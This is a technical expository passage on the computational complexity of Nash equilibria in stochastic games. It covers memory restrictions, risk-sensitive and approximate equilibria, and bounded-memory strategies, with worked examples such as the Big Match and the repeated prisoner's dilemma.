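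In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) prove that the constrained existence problem remains undecidable for turn-based games without chance if the players can randomise, even when all nonzero rewards come at final states. Some concurrent games, such as Hide-or-Run, have no equilibrium, and it is undecidable whether a given concurrent game has one.

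Henzinger and Thejaswini note that a small change to the original proof makes it work for subgame-perfect equilibria as well.

### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The table shows how various restrictions affect the constrained existence problem in finite turn-based games. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial storage.

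| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Pure strategies | Undecidable |
| Finite memory of any size | Undecidable |
| No chance states | Undecidable |
| Subgame-perfect equilibria | Undecidable |
| Pure strategies and no chance states | In PSPACE |
| Positional strategies | NP-complete |
| Memoryless strategies | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Fixed number of memory states, pure strategies | In NP |
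| Fixed number of memory states, randomised strategies | In PSPACE |
| Each player must win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1 | Polynomial time for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives |

For positional strategies, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess one move per state and check the result in polynomial time. If the strategies use a fixed number of memory states, the algorithm can also guess how the memory works and then look for a positional or memoryless equilibrium in the product of the game and the memory.

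Memoryless strategies are harder to handle than positional ones because the algorithm also has to find the probabilities with which players choose their moves. Ummels and Wojtczak express the conditions for a memoryless equilibrium as polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Deciding whether these have a solution is a problem in the existential theory of the reals, which is in PSPACE, so the equilibrium problem is too.

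The solutions can be irrational. In one of their games, players 1 and 2 take turns to leave or stay. A player who leaves wins with probability 1/2, and player 0 loses. If the player stays, chance ends the game with probability p. Player 3 then wins, and the player whose turn it was wins with probability 1/2. Otherwise, player 0 either continues, with probability x, or ends the game in favour of the player whose turn it was. Players 1 and 2 are willing to stay if

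1 − 2x + (1 − p)x² ≥ 0.

Player 3 wants x to be as large as this condition allows, and then wins with probability √p. For p = 1/2, player 0 continues with probability about 0.586 and player 3 wins with probability about 0.707. Ummels and Wojtczak combine several such games to show that any method for finding memoryless equilibria must also be able to compare sums of square roots with whole numbers.

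Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, prove that deciding whether a game has a memoryless equilibrium that meets given bounds on the payoffs is as hard as any problem in the existential theory of the reals. This holds even for games without chance in which no state can repeat. In such a game, you can easily find some equilibrium by working backwards from the end, so the difficulty comes from the payoff bounds. If states can repeat, deciding whether any memoryless equilibrium exists at all is just as hard.

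The probabilities in a memoryless equilibrium can also have to be double-exponentially small in the size of the game, as a five-player example in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) shows. For instance, 2^(−2^n) is double-exponentially small in n, and is about 10^(−308) for n = 10.

If each player must either win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1, then whenever any strategies achieve this, pure finite-memory strategies do too, and the question reduces to a one-player problem. For parity objectives with a bounded number of colours, the question is decidable in polynomial time.

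### Players who only look at the best or worst case

All these restrictions limit the game, the strategies or the payoffs. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) instead changes what the players care about. Its example is a choice between one dollar for certain and a lottery ticket that pays 40 dollars with probability 1/40, both worth one dollar on average. An extreme pessimist considers only the worst payoff that has positive probability, and so takes the dollar. An extreme optimist considers only the best such payoff, and so would take the ticket even if the chance of winning were one in a billion.

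In an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium, every player is one of these two types, and no player can improve the payoff they look at by changing only their own strategy.

Such players can't force player 0 to count in the six-player game. Player 0 can move straight to the marked state every time. A pessimistic monitor may then lose whether they stay or quit, so they have no reason to quit. An optimistic monitor already has some chance of winning in round 0, so quitting can't improve their best case. Player 0 therefore wins with probability 1 without any memory.

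Players may still need memory in other games. Suppose two pessimists take turns, and whoever ends the game gets 1 while the other gets 2. If nobody ever ends it, both get 0. A coin toss that both can see decides who goes first. We want an equilibrium in which each player's worst payoff is 1. The first player can end the game at once, because the other threatens never to end it otherwise, but both players have to remember who went first. Without the visible coin toss, one of them would have to choose at random who ends the game, and that player could gain by always leaving it to the other.

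A pessimist's worst payoff stays at 1 as long as one play with positive probability gives them 1 and leaves them no way to do better. Brice and colleagues say such a play anchors the player. In the example, the plays in which a player goes first anchor that player. In general, players only have to remember which players the current play must still anchor, or who has deviated and needs to be punished.

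When play branches at random in a turn-based game, the players still to be anchored are divided among the branches, though a player who randomises may need an anchor in several. Brice and colleagues show that p players then need to distinguish at most 3p − 2 non-empty sets. A game with n states therefore needs at most 3np − 2n + p + 1 memory states, which is 2,811 for ten players and 100 states. A computer can guess strategies of this size and check them in polynomial time, so the constrained existence problem is in NP. It is NP-complete in general and solvable in polynomial time if all players are optimists.

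Henzinger and Thejaswini extended the NP-completeness result to concurrent stopping games in 2026. When many pessimists randomise at the same time, the number of sets to remember can grow exponentially with the number of players. The description of the game then grows exponentially too, because it must list what happens for every combination of their actions, so the memory remains polynomial in the size of the description. The punishers do not need a shared source of randomness, because memoryless strategies with independent randomisation can hold a deviator's best or worst case as low as possible.

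The drawback is that the players ignore how likely each payoff is. A pessimist who wants to win sees no difference between winning with probability 0.001 and with probability 0.999, since both leave some chance of losing. We therefore can't ask for an equilibrium in which such a player wins with probability at least 0.9. Even when we only ask that player 0 wins with probability 1, the answer may differ from the one for Nash equilibria. In the six-player game, player 0 can win with probability 1 without memory against extreme players, but needs infinite memory if the monitors care about their exact chances.

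Brice and colleagues suggest extreme pessimism as a model of safety-critical systems, where any chance of failure is unacceptable, and extreme optimism as a model of hackers who can keep trying until they succeed. The method does not require the exact probabilities of chance events, which can be an advantage in these cases. A less extreme alternative, the entropic risk measure, gives extra weight to bad or good payoffs but still depends on their probabilities. It includes ordinary expected payoffs as a special case, so the general problem is again undecidable. Henzinger and Thejaswini propose studying players who ignore only bad outcomes whose probability is below a fixed tolerance, but it is not yet known whether the problem is decidable for them.

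## What is lost by limiting memory, and does near-optimal play need less?

In the undecidable games, players act on any gain, however small. Players who ignore gains below some small ε can often manage with much less memory, especially if play is certain to end. But even in very small games, a player with limited memory or randomness can lose almost all of the payoff they could otherwise get, and allowing a small error doesn't always help.

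### Small games with large losses

Ummels and Wojtczak give a three-player game where player 0 can win only by randomising. Player 1 can leave or continue, and then player 2 has the same choice. If both continue, player 0 wins and decides which of the other two also wins. Suppose a player who leaves wins with probability 1/2, and player 0 then loses. If player 0 tosses a fair coin to decide, players 1 and 2 each win with probability 1/2 by continuing, so neither has a reason to leave. If player 0 must use a pure strategy, one of the others is sure to lose by continuing and therefore leaves.

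Player 0 therefore wins with probability 1 in an equilibrium with randomisation, but with probability 0 in every pure equilibrium. More memory doesn't help, because only one history leads to player 0's choice. Allowing an error of 0.1 doesn't help either, because the player who would lose can gain 1/2 by leaving.

In another of their games, discussed above, player 0 needs one bit of memory to deter players 1 and 2 from diverting play. Player 0 loses after a diversion, but remembers which of them caused it and lets the other win.

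Suppose player 0 has no memory and lets player 1 win with probability q after any diversion. If player 0 wins the game with probability w, player 1 can gain qw by always diverting play, and player 2 can gain (1 − q)w. At least one of these gains is w/2 or more. So if no player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating, player 0 wins with probability at most 0.2, whereas with one bit of memory it can win with probability 1.

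Ummels and Wojtczak's 2009 paper uses a different example, in which players 1 and 2 need memory to take turns at winning. Each of them can first leave and win with probability 1/2, and player 0 wins only if neither leaves. If both stay, player 1 can either stop, in which case player 2 wins, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can either stop, in which case players 1 and 2 both lose, or toss a coin. On heads player 1 wins, and on tails the move returns to player 1.

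In one equilibrium, player 1 passes and player 2 tosses the coin in the first round, and both stop at the first opportunity in any later round. Each then wins with probability 1/2, and neither gains by deviating. This equilibrium is impossible without memory, because if player 2 ever tosses the coin, player 1 does best to keep passing until the coin lands heads, and player 2 never wins.

### Switching to memoryless play

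After the first round of that equilibrium, the players follow memoryless strategies. Henzinger and Thejaswini say that strategies have a memory horizon if the players may use the whole history for a fixed number of state visits and then play without memory. The memoryless strategies they switch to may depend on the history up to that point. Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that in a stopping game, every equilibrium has an approximate version with a memory horizon.

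Let N be the number of non-terminal states and p the smallest positive transition probability. By the same bound that we used against finite machines, the probability that play is still going after kN moves is at most λ^k. The players can't get round this by choosing their moves with tiny probabilities, because randomising never keeps play going more reliably than the best pure strategy would. Here

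λ = 1 − p^N.

Suppose all payoffs lie between −R and R, and the players follow an equilibrium for kN visits before switching to arbitrary memoryless strategies. If nobody deviates, the switch changes each player's expected payoff by at most 2Rλ^k. If a player deviates, the switch raises that player's expected payoff by at most the same amount. Nobody could gain by deviating from the original equilibrium, so nobody can now gain more than 4Rλ^k. This gain is at most δ when λ^k ≤ δ/(4R).

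This covers deviations that use unlimited memory. The players' payoffs may shift by up to δ/2. A single planner could avoid the shift by choosing memoryless play that reaches each final state with the same probability as before, but players who randomise separately may not be able to.

Take a game with 3 non-terminal states, a smallest probability of 1/2, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1. Then λ is 7/8. Henzinger and Thejaswini reserve half of the error for rounding in their algorithm, so they need

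(7/8)^K ≤ 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

The smallest such K is 33, so the horizon is 3 · 33 = 99 visits. Reducing the error to 0.01 lengthens the horizon only to 153 visits. Adding states lengthens it much more, to about 45,000 visits with 10 non-terminal states and an error of 0.1.

The error is measured from the start of the game. Since the memoryless strategies are arbitrary, a player who reaches the horizon may be able to gain a lot by deviating from that point on. This hardly affects the player's expected payoff at the start, because play so rarely gets that far, but the approximate version may be far from subgame-perfect.

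### An algorithm for approximate equilibria

The horizon makes an approximate version of the constrained existence problem decidable for stopping games. The algorithm must answer "yes" if an exact equilibrium meets the payoff bounds, and "no" if even ε-equilibria can't meet them to within ε. Either answer is acceptable in all other cases, which is why the algorithm can't be used to decide whether programs halt. If a program halts only after a very long time, its game has near-equilibria of the required kind but no exact one, so the algorithm may give either answer.

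Testing for an ε-equilibrium requires only two numbers for each player: the expected payoff if everyone follows the plan, and the most that player could get by deviating. For every player, the second number may exceed the first by at most ε. The algorithm works backwards from the horizon to find which combinations of these numbers are possible.

1. For each state, it lists the combinations that memoryless strategies can produce.
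2. To go back one stage, it considers all the ways in which the players could randomise at that stage, and all the listed combinations that could apply afterwards. A player's payoff from following the plan is an average over everyone's actions. The payoff from deviating is the average for whichever of the player's own actions is best.
3. At the start of the game, it checks whether any listed combination meets the bounds and leaves nobody with too much to gain.

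The lists would be infinite, so the algorithm rounds payoffs to a grid. In the example with 99 visits, a grid spacing of 1/2,000 keeps the total rounding error to 100/2,000 = 0.05. (The published formula uses K where it should use KN, which makes the grid too coarse. A finer grid fixes this, and the running time remains exponential.)

The algorithm's running time is exponential in the size of the game but only polynomial in the number of digits of ε. A small change makes the algorithm work for pure equilibria.

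Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, even for turn-based games. They turn a logical formula into a game where a player called Eve sets some of the variables and chance sets the others. Chance then picks one clause of the formula, and Eve must name a true literal in it. Whenever a variable gets a value, a player assigned to that value can end the game, which makes Eve lose and everyone else win. If that player lets the game continue and Eve later falsely names the opposite value, the player loses, so the player has a reason to end the game first if Eve is going to lie.

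For example, suppose the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y", which are both true exactly when x and y differ. If chance sets y first, Eve can set x to the opposite value, remember both values and always tell the truth. If Eve must set x first, chance gives y the same value half the time, and Eve must then lie about one of the clauses.

The proof needs an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of variables, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a fixed error such as 0.1.

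### How far player 0 needs to count

In the six-player game with the monitors, player 0 must halve c_n, the probability of reaching the marked state, in every round. Play reaches each round half as often as the one before, so player 0 can stop counting early if a small error is allowed.

Suppose player 0 counts correctly up to round m and then keeps c_n at 2^(−m). From round m on, the B-monitors win with a probability that is 2^(−m)/12 below the 1/6 they would get by quitting. Play reaches round m with probability 2^(−m), so no monitor can gain more than

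2^(−m) · 2^(−m)/12 = 1/(12 · 4^m).

| Last round counted | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12, or about 0.083 |
| 1 | 1/48, or about 0.021 |
| 2 | 1/192, or about 0.005 |
| 5 | 1/12,288, or about 0.00008 |
| 10 | 1/12,582,912, or about 0.00000008 |

With an allowed error of 0.1, player 0 doesn't need to count at all and can always move straight to the marked state. A more careful memoryless strategy does better. If player 0 makes c_n equal to 2/5 in odd rounds and 1/5 in even rounds after round 0, as the single planner did, only B₀ can gain. In round 2, B₀ wins with probability 7/60 by staying and 1/6 by quitting. Play reaches round 2 with probability 1/4, so the gain is

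1/4 · (1/6 − 7/60) = 1/80.

Player 0 still wins with probability 1 in all these near-equilibria. In an exact equilibrium, a chain of earlier and earlier quitting rules out such mistakes, but monitors who ignore small gains never start that chain.

The general bound gives a far longer horizon than this game requires. For ten non-terminal states and a smallest probability of 1/4, the horizon is about 46 million visits for an error of 0.1, and the six-player game has more than ten non-terminal states.

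### Why the argument fails when play may never end

In the Big Match, play may continue past any horizon, and the long-run average then depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose player 1 follows Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy with a reserve of 9 for a million stages, then switches to a memoryless strategy. The opponent picks 0 for the first million stages. The probability that player 1 never predicts 1 in that time is greater than

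(1 − 1/100) · (1 − 1/121) · (1 − 1/144) · … = 9/10.

After the switch, the opponent can hold player 1 to 0, as it can against any memoryless strategy. Any prediction of 1 before the switch is wrong. Player 1 therefore gets 0 overall, although the original strategy guarantees 0.45. A later switch doesn't help, because the probability that play is still going never falls below 9/10.

In the repeated Hide-or-Run game, however, small risks add up. Suppose a player takes a 0.5% risk on the first trip, halves it on each trip up to the tenth, and then keeps it at about 0.001%. An opponent who always throws has a 50% chance of hitting the player within the next 71,000 trips, and is certain to do so eventually. If the player stops running to avoid this risk, they may never get home again.

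In a discounted game, players lose little payoff if they switch to memoryless play late in the game. But long-run average and Büchi objectives give the distant future at least as much weight as the present.

### Fixing the memory in advance

If we limit the players' memory from the start, we no longer need to assume that play ends. Asadi and colleagues allow only memoryless strategies in turn-based games with rewards at final states. If a game has an exact memoryless equilibrium within given payoff bounds, their algorithm finds a memoryless ε-equilibrium that meets the bounds to within ε. It guesses the strategies' probabilities and then checks whether any player could gain too much by deviating. The search problem is in the class FNP^NP, where the checking step may call a subroutine that solves NP problems. The corresponding yes-or-no problem is NP-hard even with the allowance for error.

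The guessed probabilities may have to be extremely small. Suppose that on each visit to a state, a player moves to one ending with probability 10^(−300), to another with probability 2 · 10^(−300), and otherwise returns to the same state. Play eventually reaches the first ending with probability 1/3. Rounding both numbers to 0 would keep play in that state forever, but changing each by 1% would barely change the 1/3. The algorithm therefore stores probabilities as floating-point numbers, with a few significant digits and an exponent.

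These equilibria can remain equilibria even when a player may use memory to deviate. When everyone else plays without memory and the states are visible, a player faces a finite MDP and has a positional best reply. But a memoryless equilibrium may not exist within the payoff bounds, as in the game where player 0 must remember who diverted play. Henzinger and Thejaswini also object that a memoryless robot would have to do the same thing every time it returned to a location. One can add memory to the description of the game, but this can make the game much larger.

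Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, study games where players see only signals, care about long-run averages, and each have a given number of memory states. For a fixed number of players, an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether an ε-equilibrium exists within these memory limits, even for ε = 0. For positive ε, finding one is in FNP^NP, provided that an equilibrium with error below ε/3 also exists within the limits. Without a limit on the number of memory states, no algorithm can always find the best finite-memory strategy, even for one player.

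Limiting memory doesn't make the problem easy. Approximating the best result is NP-hard even for one player with no memory who only has to reach a target. In the proof, a clause of a logical formula is picked at random, hidden from the player, who then chooses a truth value for each variable in turn. The player reaches the target if these values make the clause true. Since the player doesn't know the clause, they can be sure of reaching the target only by choosing values that satisfy the whole formula.

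### When an opponent has more memory

Bose and colleagues consider only deviations that stay within the memory limits, so their equilibrium may no longer be an equilibrium if one player gets an extra memory state.

In the Big Match, a strategy that is optimal against an opponent with one memory state can earn 0 against an opponent with two. Suppose player 1 may use two memory states and the opponent only one. Player 1 tosses a fair coin for the first prediction and predicts 0 forever after, and the opponent tosses a fair coin at every stage. Player 1 then expects 1/2, and neither player can do better within these limits. But an opponent with two memory states can pick 0 at the first stage and 1 forever after. If player 1 starts by predicting 1, the prediction is wrong and the payoff is 0 forever. If player 1 starts by predicting 0, all later predictions are wrong, so the long-run average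 is also 0.

Giving player 1 more memory states doesn't solve this problem. The opponent can still defeat every finite machine by picking 1 only rarely for a long time and then always. The opponent doesn't need to count stages if they switch with a tiny probability after each one, so two memory states are enough to hold any finite machine's payoff close to 0.

In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025), players see all states and actions, discount later rewards, and base each choice on the current state and the last K stages. If everyone else plays this way, a player has a K-stage strategy that does at least as well as any other, even one with unlimited memory, because events from more than K stages ago no longer affect what the others do. If the others look back different distances, the player needs to match only the longest.

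Zhu and Lin prove that equilibria of this kind exist for every K. A memoryless equilibrium qualifies for every K, so existence alone is not surprising, but looking back can make better equilibria possible. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect at every stage. In this example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without memory, the only equilibrium is for both to defect forever. Players who look back one stage can play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. This is an equilibrium if the discount factor, which is the weight of each stage relative to the one before, is at least 2/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, each player gets a total of 30, compared with 10 if both always defect.

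A player may need to look back further if the opponent secretly draws one of several strategies before play begins. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to draw a strategy that shows heads 60% of the time or one that shows heads 40% of the time, independently at each stage, and the player tries to guess what comes next. The best guess depends on whether heads or tails has come up more often so far, and the last K stages may not be enough to tell. Zhu and Lin show that finding a best reply to such an opponent means solving a POMDP in which the opponent's strategy is the hidden part of the state.

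They also prove that in a repeated game, a single secret draw among memoryless strategies at the start has the same effect on a player's payoff as a fresh draw at every stage. The proof covers only players who themselves ignore the past. If the opponent secretly draws between always showing heads and always showing tails, a player who remembers one stage guesses correctly from the second stage on, but would be right only half the time against fresh draws.

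Zhu and Lin connect these results to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field often look for memoryless equilibria, but Zhu and Lin consider it unrealistic to assume that every opponent is memoryless. They suggest recurrent neural networks and transformers as practical ways to implement strategies that look back a fixed number of stages. An agent that keeps learning during play follows a single strategy that may depend on the whole history, so the theorem about best replies doesn't apply to its opponents.

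Even opponents who remember only a fixed number of past stages can be hard to learn to play against. Ten stages of the prisoner's dilemma can play out in 4^10 = 1,048,576 ways, and an opponent who remembers ten stages can respond differently to each. Zhu and Lin show how small changes to a multi-agent game can produce arbitrarily hard learning tasks for a single agent.
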